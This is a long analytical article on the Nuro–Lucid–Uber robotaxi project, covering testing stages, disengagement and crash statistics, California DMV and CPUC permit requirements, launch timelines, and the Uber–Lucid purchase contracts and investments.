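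In Houston, tests with an operator cover more kinds of road than Nuro's planned driverless operations. According to Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for Texas police and fire crews, the Gravity may drive itself on highways with limits up to 70 mph when an operator is present. Without one, it must stay on surface streets and at or below 45 mph. With or without an operator, it may drive itself in light rain and moderate fog but must stop for heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or ice. Because the supervised tests include highways, a single total for supervised miles would mix very different kinds of driving, and highway miles are weak evidence of how safely the car handles a busy crosswalk.

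When the operator takes over during a supervised test, nobody finds out what the car would have done, so engineers have to go back to simulation to estimate it. Supervised testing also depends on an alert operator, and the operator of Uber's test car was not alert before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe.

### Employee rides with a safety operator

In April, Uber employees began taking rides, which added passengers and the app to the road tests. In a statement quoted by Electrek, Nuro said the aim was to connect the software, the car and the rider experience "in a live operating environment". A car can drive safely and still wait on the wrong side of a busy road, or brake so sharply at yellow lights that people feel sick. Riders also leave doors open, forget bags and change their minds about where they are going. Engineers alone in a test car will miss many of these problems.

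The rides are weaker evidence of how the service will work without staff on board. Uber chose the riders, who work for the company and knew they were in a test. The operator could also shut a half-closed door or help a confused passenger. The companies have not published the number of rides, the riders' ratings or how often the operator had to step in.

### Driverless testing

When a car with nobody in the driver's seat stops behind a parked delivery truck, there is no operator to steer it around the truck. Driverless tests can therefore show how often the car gets stuck, how long it blocks traffic, and how quickly remote staff get it moving again. Supervised tests give poor figures for all three because the operator tends to end the problem early.

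They also test what happens when police or firefighters have to deal with an empty car. Under Nuro's Texas plan, a Gravity that police pull over disables its motors, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights. It drives itself again only after an officer has told Nuro's remote staff that it can go. After a crash, it does not try to drive itself. Remote staff may be able to move a stopped car by teleoperation, so the remote control Nuro used with its delivery robots apparently still has a role.

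The upgrades to the cars' hardware and software make the earlier miles less useful as evidence. If a new sensor has a different blind spot, a year of good driving with the old sensor shows little about how the car will handle that spot. Nuro says it requires a risk assessment and further testing for any change made after a driverless release has passed its tests, but it has not said how much of the Gravity's earlier testing it repeated.

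The new tests involve a fleet of more than 100 cars. It is unclear how many of them drive empty on a given day, and the companies have not published a figure for driverless miles.

### What the public records contain

California requires companies to report each disengagement during testing. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take over at once. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these totals from the DMV's data, in which each reporting year ends on 30 November:

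| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group fighting an Uber ballot measure on legal liability, concluded that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human help. The 646-mile figure is an average, so some stretches without help were longer. More importantly, none of these miles came from a Gravity driving itself, because the reporting year ended just before autonomous Gravity tests began.

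The figures are still relevant because the Gravity uses a later version of Nuro's system. Nuro's average fell by about two-thirds in a year, and the company ought to explain why. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets, tried out new sensors or told its operators to take over sooner. It is impossible to tell from the totals which of these causes contributed.

The same problem makes comparisons between companies unreliable. If the table measured safety, Zoox would be three times as safe as Waymo, which few people in the industry would accept. The Robot Report points out that companies report their own figures and that each decides what counts as a disengagement. One operator might take over whenever a cyclist wobbles, while another waits to see whether the car reacts. The second will report fewer disengagements but have more close calls. A company could also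 improve its figures by testing only on wide, empty roads.

Waymo's row also leaves out most of Waymo's operations. Companies do not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, the kind that covers a public service, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports also exclude simulation, private tracks and other states, so they omit Nuro's work in Las Vegas and Houston. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

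In February 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with more specific measures, including traffic violations, cars that get stuck and hard braking. A braking event would count if the car braked harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slowed by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. A fixed threshold leaves less to each company's judgment, but the counts would still need context, because hard braking is sometimes the right response.

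Collision reports depend less on an operator's caution than disengagement reports do. California DMV (2026) lists three Nuro collisions in 2025, on 10 June, 30 July and 2 September. The first two happened before Lucid had delivered any cars for the engineering fleet, and all three happened before Nuro's system drove a Gravity on public roads. Nuro had three collisions in 157,561 miles, or one per 52,500 miles, compared with four in 210,544 miles, or one per 52,600, in the previous reporting year. The collision rate hardly changed, while disengagements per mile tripled.

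That is weak evidence, because with only three collisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18,000 miles to one per 255,000. The list also includes any collision that damaged property, even slightly, and some may have happened while a person was driving.

Federal regulators also collect crash reports, under a Standing General Order. They do not adjust the counts for miles driven (Safe Self Drive, *The AV Monthly Supercut*, 2026), so a company can have more crashes in the data simply because it drives more. The data available early in 2026 ended on 15 January, only weeks into the Gravity's supervised tests.

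Nuro advertises how many autonomous miles it has driven without an "at-fault incident". That count leaves out crashes that somebody else caused, including any that a more careful driver would have avoided. The companies have published no totals for autonomous miles or disengagements for the Gravity. If the DMV keeps to last year's timetable, its next annual figures will come out in February 2027, midway through the quarter in which Uber plans to launch.

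### Why deaths are too rare to count

No company can determine before launch whether its car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, which is the obvious test of safety.

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile. If deaths happen independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if the fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to the 300 clean runs on the track.

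American drivers had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to estimates by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet must drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) without a death. A hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would cover 7.3 million miles a year, so they would take about 34 years. The human rate fell to about 1.1 in 2025, so the same fleet would need 273 million miles, or about 37 years, to match it.

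The 250 million miles understates the difficulty, because a car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. After a single death, the fleet would need about 395 million miles in all to support the same claim, which would take 54 years. The national death rate also includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads. A fair comparison for a new SUV on suburban streets would probably use a lower human rate, and so require more miles.

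Nuro has driven far too few test miles to show that its cars' death rate is as low as that of human drivers. If nobody died in its 157,561 California test miles, the upper bound is about 1,900 deaths per 100 million miles. If all 100 cars drove 200 driverless miles a day from 24 November to the end of March, they would cover 2.6 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound would be about a hundred times the human death rate.

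Consumer Watchdog argues against Nuro by quoting the research organization RAND on the need for "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions of miles" to prove safety. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every new robotaxi. Waymo also lacked such proof when it opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020. Only a large fleet can cover that distance quickly. The 35,000 or more cars that Uber now plans, according to Electrek, would cover 250 million miles in 36 days at the same daily distance, but by then an unsafe system could have killed many people.

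### What developers measure instead

Less severe crashes are much more common, so comparing a fleet with human drivers on them takes fewer miles. Suppose human drivers in a city have four crashes with a reported injury per million miles. A fleet could show, with the same 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher by driving 750,000 miles without such a crash. A hundred cars could drive that in 38 days. The test is feasible even though a real fleet will need more miles, because it will have some crashes, often when other drivers run into its cars.

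Minor and fatal crashes often have different causes. Many minor crashes are low-speed rear-end collisions at traffic lights, while speed and alcohol play a large part in deaths. A robotaxi could have few minor crashes and still have a rare fault that makes it fail to detect a person lying in the road. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas robotaxi companies have to report them, so a comparison that ignores this difference can make a robotaxi seem less safe than it is.

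Developers can also simulate severe crashes directly. In 2021, Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method is useful because it tests the situations that kill people, but it only includes mistakes that humans make, and a self-driving car may make new ones.

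Scenario tests have a similar gap. Engineers can measure how the car performs in each situation on their list, but they need road data to know how common each situation is, and the list is never complete. This gives Nuro a strong reason to expand slowly after launch, driving enough miles in each new area to find problems while the fleet is still small.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven enough miles to allow a direct comparison with human drivers on injuries. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published one in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver through January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and its mileage from the company. They took human crash data for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the places where Waymo operated, and compared 11 types of crash separately.

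Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types. The paper did not test deaths separately because 56.7 million miles is still too few to do so.

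The authors work for Waymo, and their result depends on how well they matched the human drivers used for comparison. Still, the crash reports are public, and an effect this large would be hard to explain by a poor match alone. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on similar streets.

Waymo's raw collision figures look less impressive, which shows how much the method of measurement matters. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, drawing on California data, puts Waymo at 7.1 collisions per 100,000 completed trips in the last quarter of 2025. That figure comes without a comparison to human drivers and does not separate minor collisions from those that cause serious injury.

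Waymo's results do not transfer to the Gravity, because Nuro has different software, sensors and remote staff, and its car has different brakes. They show that a robotaxi can be much safer than a human driver, so Nuro's goal is realistic, but they do not show that Nuro has reached it. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, and Waymo's good record on the same streets was no guide to how Cruise's cars would behave. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian underneath it after another car had knocked the pedestrian into its path, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

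## The permits California requires

The DMV could stop Cruise because no company may run self-driving cars on California's public roads without the DMV's permission. To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Nuro has the DMV's permission to drive the Gravity with nobody at the wheel, but the only CPUC permit it is known to have for the car requires a safety operator and forbids fares.

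### Why two agencies are involved

California regulated passenger carriers long before it had self-driving cars. The CPUC licenses limousine and charter companies as "charter-party carriers", which state law defines as anyone engaged in "the transportation of persons by motor vehicle for compensation". Robotaxi companies fit that definition. The legislature put the DMV in charge of self-driving cars on public roads in 2014, according to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a set of rules that a CPUC commissioner proposed in September.

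The DMV therefore decides whether the Gravity can drive safely, and the CPUC decides whether its operator can look after passengers. If a stranger tries to climb into a Gravity waiting at a red light, for example, the DMV looks at whether the car obeys the light and avoids hitting the stranger. The CPUC looks at whether the company has a plan for hostile people outside the car and a way for the rider to get help.

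Cities have little say in where robotaxis operate, so Palo Alto could object to the Gravity but could not keep it out. When Waymo asked to expand in southern California, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled robotaxis could block its trolleys, and that local governments should help decide where the cars operate. CPUC staff dismissed the protest because it reopened questions the commissioners had already settled (CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)).

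### The DMV's three permits

The California DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, driverless testing and public deployment. According to its lists, 26 companies could test with an operator in autumn 2026, six could test without one, and four could deploy.

A permit to test with an operator covers every public road in the state, so Nuro can already test supervised Lucid Gravitys in San Francisco. For driverless testing and deployment, the DMV approves specific locations, speeds, hours and weather conditions for each company.

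In 2020, when Nuro first received permission for driverless tests, applicants had to test their vehicles under controlled conditions that resembled the planned area, notify local governments, write a plan for police and train their remote operators (Law Street Media's *Nuro Allowed To Test Driverless Vehicles In California*). The DMV adopted much stricter rules on 28 April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with an operator and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy an ordinary passenger car, and it must submit a safety case (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)).

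The mileage requirement is a low bar. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, a robotaxi with the same rate has an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a robotaxi with three times that rate has a 55% chance.

The Gravity's safety case therefore matters more. According to the law firm Covington in *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), it must address at least 14 areas chosen by the DMV, which can bring in outside experts to help evaluate it. Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must also give public notice and find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules do not define "unreasonable", which leaves the agency a lot of discretion.

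Nuro probably qualified for its driverless Gravity tests under the older rules, since it says it received that permit in April and the DMV adopted the new rules only two days before the end of that month. If so, deployment may be the first stage where Nuro must defend a full safety case to the state. The rules could change again before then. Covington notes that the Teamsters union in California has promised to sue over them and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

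The DMV's lists do not give filing dates, so it is hard to tell how long the agency takes to approve a permit. Nuro, for example, received a driverless testing permit in April 2020 and a deployment permit for a paid delivery service eight months later (CREtech's *California permits Nuro AV deployment* (2020)). Those vehicles carried goods, under easier rules.

### The CPUC's four permits

The CPUC issues pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones. Each comes in a "drivered" version, with a safety operator on board, and a driverless version. A company needs the matching DMV testing permit before it can join a pilot, and a DMV deployment permit before it can charge fares (CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*).

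| Permit | Safety operator | Passengers and fares | Status for the Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV testing | On board | No fares; public rides also need a CPUC pilot permit | Nuro has it |
| DMV driverless testing | None | No fares; public rides also need a CPUC pilot permit | Nuro has it |
| DMV deployment | Not required | Fares, with a CPUC deployment permit | Apparently missing on 5 November 2026 |
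| CPUC drivered pilot | On board | Free rides | Nuro has it |
| CPUC driverless pilot | None | Free rides | No known permit |
| CPUC drivered deployment | On board | Paid rides | No known permit |
| CPUC driverless deployment | None | Paid rides | No known permit |

The drivered pilot also forbids shared rides between strangers, according to CPUC (2022). In the driverless pilot, passengers must be able to reach a remote operator throughout the ride.

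New applicants also have to attest to 30 days of driving on California roads. Baker says this is meant to give the fleet some local experience before it carries passengers.

For either driverless permit, the company must write a passenger safety plan. The plan must cover how riders identify the right car, get in and out, and reach the company during a ride, and what staff do if someone threatens a rider. It must also work for passengers with disabilities. The rider's initials on the Gravity's roof lights would help riders identify the car, but a blind rider needs another way to find it. Waymo's plan lets riders sound the horn.

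Staff review a company's first application for paid driverless service and draft a resolution, then the commissioners vote on it. Staff can approve later changes themselves, such as a larger service area. Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on limited grounds, such as an error in the application or a conflict with the law.

### Where the Gravity may drive empty

In March 2025 Nuro's driverless testing permit covered only two models of delivery robot, in a few towns on the San Francisco Peninsula and in the South Bay (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025)). The DMV extended the permit to the Gravity in the spring of 2026.

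Nuro dates the extension to April, as does Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*, while Faisal (2026) gives May. April is more likely, because Nuro should know when it received its own permit. The May date probably comes from the news coverage after 8 May, when Nuro announced that it had also secured the CPUC's drivered pilot permit.

The permit allows the Gravity to drive without an operator in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at any hour and at up to 45 mph. It may drive on wet roads, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. These limits had not changed when the DMV updated its list on 5 November.

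San Francisco is its own county, so the permit doesn't cover it. All four test cities are in Santa Clara County, and even the nearest, Palo Alto, is about 30 miles from downtown San Francisco. However, the headline of *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, places the November tests "in San Francisco", and other outlets used similar wording. Nuro would need the DMV to add San Francisco to the permit before an empty Gravity could legally drive there.

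The speed limit also rules out freeways at normal speeds. A driverless Gravity going from Sunnyvale to San Francisco International Airport would have to take surface streets up the Peninsula. The airport is in San Mateo County, so the county boundary is not an obstacle, but the airport would have to consent, and the CPUC has so far barred driverless pilots from airports. Baker's proposal would lift that ban.

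### What is still missing

The requirements for driverless employee rides are unclear. Nuro has written that its CPUC permit "does not authorize driverless passenger operations", which suggests it needs the driverless pilot permit first. But the CPUC may not require that permit for employee rides. Uber's staff began taking supervised rides in April, before Nuro announced any CPUC permit for passengers. Waymo began giving its own employees driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, before the CPUC approved its driverless pilot that November. However, Uber's employees do not work for Nuro, so the agencies could treat them differently from Waymo's.

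Nuro needs the driverless pilot permit to offer free public rides. It already has the required DMV permit, so it mainly still needs the passenger safety plan and the 30-day attestation. If the 30 days must be driverless and started on 24 November, they end on 24 December.

Paid public rides require two more permits: a DMV deployment permit that covers the Gravity and a CPUC driverless deployment permit. As of May, Nuro had not applied for either, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*, though it may have done so since.

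The DMV's November list of companies with permission to deploy includes Nuro, but the entry almost certainly describes Nuro's old delivery permit, not permission to carry paying passengers in the Gravity. It names no vehicle, and it covers the same two counties at the same 25 to 35 mph as the DMV's list in March 2025, six months before Lucid delivered the first test car. Nuro may therefore be able to amend this permit instead of applying for a new one. That might save little work, since Covington reports that permit changes can trigger further mileage and safety-case requirements.

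### Whether Uber needs its own permit

Uber's existing California license does not cover robotaxis. The CPUC licenses Uber's ordinary service as a transportation network company, a category for apps that connect riders with people driving their own cars. CPUC staff wrote in the August decision on Waymo that robotaxi services do not belong in that category.

Uber also cannot easily apply for the driverless permits itself. The CPUC requires the carrier to have a DMV permit, and Uber is on none of the DMV's lists. Nuro is the natural applicant, since it already has permits from both agencies.

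A carrier may normally use only vehicles that it owns or leases, but Uber or its fleet partners plan to own the cars. The CPUC has made exceptions for cars owned by a carrier's parent company. Uber has invested in Nuro but is not its parent, so the simplest solution would probably be for Nuro to lease the cars from their owners. The CPUC also requires commercial registration for paid service, but it has let pilot programs use cars with manufacturer plates.

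It remains unclear whether Uber needs a separate permit to take bookings and collect fares. The CPUC's comment on Waymo does not settle this, because Waymo runs the cars and sells the rides itself.

### Is early 2027 realistic?

The CPUC publishes filing and approval dates for its driverless deployment program. Only Cruise and Waymo had applied by 25 February 2026, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026). The last approval in this table comes from the August decision:

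| Request | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first paid driverless service | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo, first paid driverless service | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Cruise, expansion | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo, San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
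| Waymo, more of the state and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

If approval took as long as Cruise's did, Nuro would have had to file by 3 September 2026 to win it by 31 March 2027, the last day of the launch quarter. That was almost three months before the companies announced the driverless tests. An application filed on 1 December would be approved in late June if it took as long as Cruise's, or in late July if it took as long as Waymo's.

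Nuro might do better than that, because the CPUC has more experience now and a service in Palo Alto and Sunnyvale would probably meet less resistance than Cruise and Waymo met in San Francisco, where city agencies challenged the 2023 approvals. It is hard to say what is normal from only two first-time applicants. But Waymo's latest request took more than six months, even though the company had been selling rides for years. Three months in, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it keeps children from riding alone and protects riders during major disruptions, and Nuro will probably get the same questions.

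Paid driverless rides by the end of March look unlikely, unless Nuro applied earlier than is publicly known. Even if the CPUC matched the 54 days it spent on San José, Nuro would have to file by 5 February to meet that date. Waymo filed for each of its three expansions only after the DMV had approved the new territory. If Nuro followed the same order, it would have 73 days from the November announcement to complete its driverless miles, finish the safety case and pass the DMV's review.

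A free launch is much more plausible. The companies have promised to open the service to the public, and the driverless pilot would let them do so without charging. Zoox has already done this. It was opening its San Francisco waitlist in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and still gave free rides there the following August (Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). Zoox's long wait to charge fares is a poor guide to Nuro's, though, because Zoox's vehicle, unlike the Gravity, has no steering wheel or pedals and needed a federal exemption before the company could charge.

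The wait for a driverless pilot permit is harder to estimate because pilot applications do not go through the same public process. Nuro's drivered permit does not help with the estimate, because the company announced the approval without saying when it had applied.

Even after launch, a company needs the DMV's approval for seven kinds of change under the April rules, including changes to the days of operation. Expanding the driverless area also requires the DMV's approval, so Uber could have to wait again before adding each new group of Bay Area cities. For a paid driverless service, the expansion would also need the CPUC's approval, while under the driverless pilot Nuro would only have to tell the CPUC within one business day.

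### Reporting problems

The April rules require companies to report hard braking and stuck cars, as the DMV proposed in February, along with system failures and miles driven.

Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a robotaxi appears to break a traffic law. The notice goes to the permit holder, which has 72 hours to respond. The rules use the term "manufacturer" for the permit holder even if, like Nuro, it did not build the car.

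Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-go zone, such as around a fire. Once notified, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. For a Gravity with a passenger on board, this could mean a sudden detour or a drop-off in the wrong place. The company must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds.

The CPUC collects separate quarterly reports on passenger service. Zoox's report for the second quarter of 2026 contains 50,433 driverless trips and 935 records of driverless cars stopping in traffic or otherwise getting stuck, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*. The records probably include a great deal of driving without passengers, because Zoox's cars with operators had 671 such records and only 771 trips. The ratio of one record for every 54 driverless trips is therefore misleading, and Nuro's figures will need the same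 caution.

### Losing a permit

A company can lose its permission quickly, as Cruise did. In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise the state's first permit for paid driverless rides. The permit allowed 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph, according to the CPUC. The commissioners approved a large expansion on 10 August 2023.

Seventy-five days later, on 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The car had dragged the pedestrian three weeks earlier. The DMV declared the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by not initially showing DMV staff the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The suspension suggests that how a company like Nuro reports a crash can matter as much as the crash itself.

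The CPUC's permission depends on the DMV's, so a DMV suspension automatically stops passenger service too. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists three Cruise permits as suspended, including one for paid rides with an operator on board. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The April rules give the DMV milder options than suspending or revoking a permit, which it can still do if it finds an unreasonable risk. It can now reduce a company's fleet, lower its cars' top speed, or keep them out of certain places and weather. If the Gravity had trouble in fog, for example, the agency could ban it only in fog.

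The rules for resuming service are less clear, because the CPUC's existing decisions conflict on whether it must make its own safety finding after the DMV restores a permit. Under Baker's proposal, the company would have to show that it had fixed the original problem. Staff could then lift the suspension or refer a difficult case to the commissioners. The earliest date for a vote on the proposal was 8 October 2026, and it is unclear whether the commissioners have adopted it.

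## Who buys, owns and builds the cars

Uber, Lucid and Nuro are separate businesses linked by contracts and by Uber's investments in the other two. No single company controls the Gravity project the way General Motors controlled Cruise, which allowed GM to end Cruise's robotaxi business on its own. If one of the three ran short of money or lost interest, the others would have to fall back on their contracts.

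### What Uber has agreed to buy

Uber and Lucid have signed two purchase contracts. The first, dated 16 July 2025, covers at least 20,000 Gravitys. A redacted copy appears in Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Uber and its fleet partners must buy 10,000 cars within a first period of redacted length, and another 10,000 within six years of the start of production. The contract also let the companies lower the total by up to 10,000 cars under redacted terms.

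In March 2026 the companies were finalizing a similar agreement for a cheaper midsize model, according to the news agency AAP. They signed it on 14 April. This second contract requires Uber and its partners to buy at least 25,000 midsize cars, according to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

The two minimums total 45,000 cars, but the April filing puts the combined commitment at 35,000 because of "offset provisions" in the first contract. Uber and Lucid have therefore used the whole 10,000-car reduction. Lucid called the deal a significant expansion in its April press release, which O'Melveny reproduced. The total commitment did grow, but Uber's minimum order for the Gravity fell by half.

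| | First contract | Second contract |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 16 July 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| Car | Gravity | Midsize |
| Minimum order | 20,000, now 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Target for start of production | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Time to buy the cars | Undisclosed for the remaining 10,000 | Six years from start of production |
| Price per car | Redacted | Not in the filing's summary |
| Uber's purchase of Lucid shares | $300 million | $200 million |

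About 71% of the cars on order are now midsize robotaxis, which Lucid has yet to put into production. It is unclear whether Uber would have to buy the other 10,000 Gravitys after all if Lucid never built the midsize model.

### What each car costs

The first contract sets the price by a formula in an exhibit that Lucid redacted. The Financial Times estimated the original order at roughly $2 billion, including Nuro's sensors, according to Capital Brief. That is about $100,000 per car. The passenger version of the Gravity starts at $81,750 without any self-driving equipment, according to Kothari, so the estimate leaves about $18,000 for the extra hardware.

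The actual price could be quite different. A buyer of 10,000 cars can normally get a discount, and in November Lucid was offering ordinary customers $15,000 off the Gravity, according to a headline on Kothari's site, InsideEVs. The contract also has a clause on changes in import duties and commodity prices, which suggests the price can change after production starts.

The April deal increased Uber's commitment by 75% in cars but, by the same rough figures, only about 35% in dollars. At $100,000 each, 10,000 Gravitys would cost $1 billion. Lucid's first midsize model, the Cosmos, should sell for around $50,000, according to *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026). If the robotaxi hardware again adds $18,000, 25,000 midsize cars would cost $1.7 billion. Lucid has not confirmed that the midsize robotaxi will be a version of the Cosmos, so the dollar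 estimate is a guess.

### How firm the orders are

Uber has said publicly how many cars it aims to deploy, but under its contract with Lucid, Uber "and/or" its fleet partners "will purchase" a minimum number. Only Uber and Lucid signed the contract, so Uber is responsible for any shortfall if the fleet partners buy too few cars.

Uber's minimum commitment depends on Lucid meeting quality thresholds, filling orders on time, supplying the volumes Uber requests and continuing to make the ordinary Gravity. Lucid may stop building that car at any time, and may then stop building the robotaxi too, so Uber's supply depends partly on whether consumers keep buying the Gravity. Lucid would first have to give Uber notice and, if Uber asked, negotiate in good faith about extending production. If they failed to agree, and Uber was not on course to reach its minimum by then, the rest of the commitment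 would lapse.

Either company can end the contract if the other commits a serious breach and does not fix it in time, or if the other goes bankrupt, has a receiver appointed or ceases to do business. The termination clause does not use the contract's broader definition of an "insolvency event", which includes a company whose liabilities exceed its assets. Lucid's shareholders' equity stood at minus $2.1 billion after the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026), but that figure probably leaves out preferred shares that Lucid has sold to its Saudi backers, so it does not prove that Lucid's liabilities exceed its assets.

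Uber may also reduce its minimum purchase in two other situations, both of which Lucid redacted. These are probably the most important redactions in the filing. Lucid promises to build a car that meets its specifications, while Uber and Nuro are responsible for the permits to run it without a driver, and Nuro for showing that it drives itself legally. If Lucid delivers good cars on time but Nuro's system is not ready, or California refuses the permits, nothing in the readable text excuses Uber from buying the cars. A sensible buyer would have insisted on a way out in that case, and one of the redacted conditions may well provide it.

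It is also unclear what Uber would owe if it bought too few cars, because Lucid redacted the limits on damages. If the companies' executives could not settle a dispute, it would go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, who can award money but cannot order Uber to take cars or Lucid to build them. The proceedings would be confidential, so outsiders might learn of a dispute only if securities law forced one of the companies to disclose it.

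The contract also puts a time limit on some of Uber's exclusivity, although the partners designed this robotaxi for Uber alone. Lucid may not do certain things for a period after production starts, ending no later than a fixed date. Lucid redacted both time limits and what it may not do. It is already working with Bolt, another ride-hailing company, on a plan for more than 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, according to another InsideEVs headline.

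### Uber's shares in Lucid

Uber bought $300 million of Lucid shares in 2025. Lucid said it would spend the money on designing and developing the robotaxi and on general corporate purposes. The purchase gave Uber a stake of about 5% and made it the second-largest shareholder after Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, according to Capital Brief. Lucid (2025) reported in November that the investment was complete.

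In April 2026 Uber agreed to pay another $200 million for 24,038,462 Lucid shares, or $8.32 each. On 4 November the shares traded at $3.46, which made Uber's April purchase worth $83 million, about 58% less than the agreed price. Uber agreed to hold these shares for 18 months, until around mid-October 2027, unless Lucid consents to an earlier sale. The same restriction on the shares from 2025 should end in the first quarter of 2027 if that purchase closed on schedule. The robotaxi service is supposed to open in the same quarter.

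Uber bought shares in Lucid instead of paying an engineering fee, which gave it a chance to profit if its own order made Lucid more valuable. So far, the investment has only tied Uber more closely to a supplier in trouble. If Lucid failed, Uber would lose both its investment and its source of cars.

### How Nuro makes money

Nuro started out delivering groceries and takeaway meals in small electric vehicles with no seats, which it designed itself. It had to pay for vehicle design, manufacturing and daily operations as well as self-driving software, and it earned a few dollars per order. In 2024 it announced a new business model, licensing the Nuro Driver.

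Under the new model, Lucid pays for the factory, Uber or its fleet partners pay for the cars, and Nuro can concentrate on the software. But Nuro now depends on other companies to build the cars and find the passengers, so a weak quarter at Lucid can delay Nuro's income even if the software is excellent.

The companies have not disclosed who pays Nuro for each Gravity, or how much. According to the filing, Lucid buys the sensors and computers as parts, so the price of the car presumably covers them. But the contract excludes the driving software from its definition of that hardware and says that Nuro is not Lucid's subcontractor. Uber or the fleet owners therefore probably pay Nuro's license fee under a separate agreement.

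The form of Nuro's fee affects each company's incentives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nuro could charge either $20,000 when a car enters service or 10 cents for every mile it drives. The two fees are equal after 200,000 miles, or about 2.7 years at 200 miles a day. With the single payment, Nuro gets money early but has less reason to keep improving an old car's software. With the fee per mile, Nuro earns nothing while a car is stuck in a depot, so it shares the risk with the owner and has a reason to make the system work in more places and weather. Uber would probably prefer the fee per mile, and a company that needs cash would prefer the single payment. The fee could also combine the two, or be a share of each fare.

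Uber has also invested in Nuro. Capital Brief called the amount undisclosed but "significant" and reported that Uber would take a seat on Nuro's board. The "USD6 billion" it attached to the funding round Uber was joining is almost certainly investors' valuation of Nuro as a whole. The board seat should give Uber early warning if the software falls behind, and the shares let Uber benefit if Nuro succeeds mainly with other customers.

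### Who will own the fleet

In Uber's ordinary business, drivers pay for the car, including repairs and depreciation, and Uber takes part of each fare. This has let Uber expand into new cities without buying vehicles. When demand falls, the driver bears the cost of the idle car.

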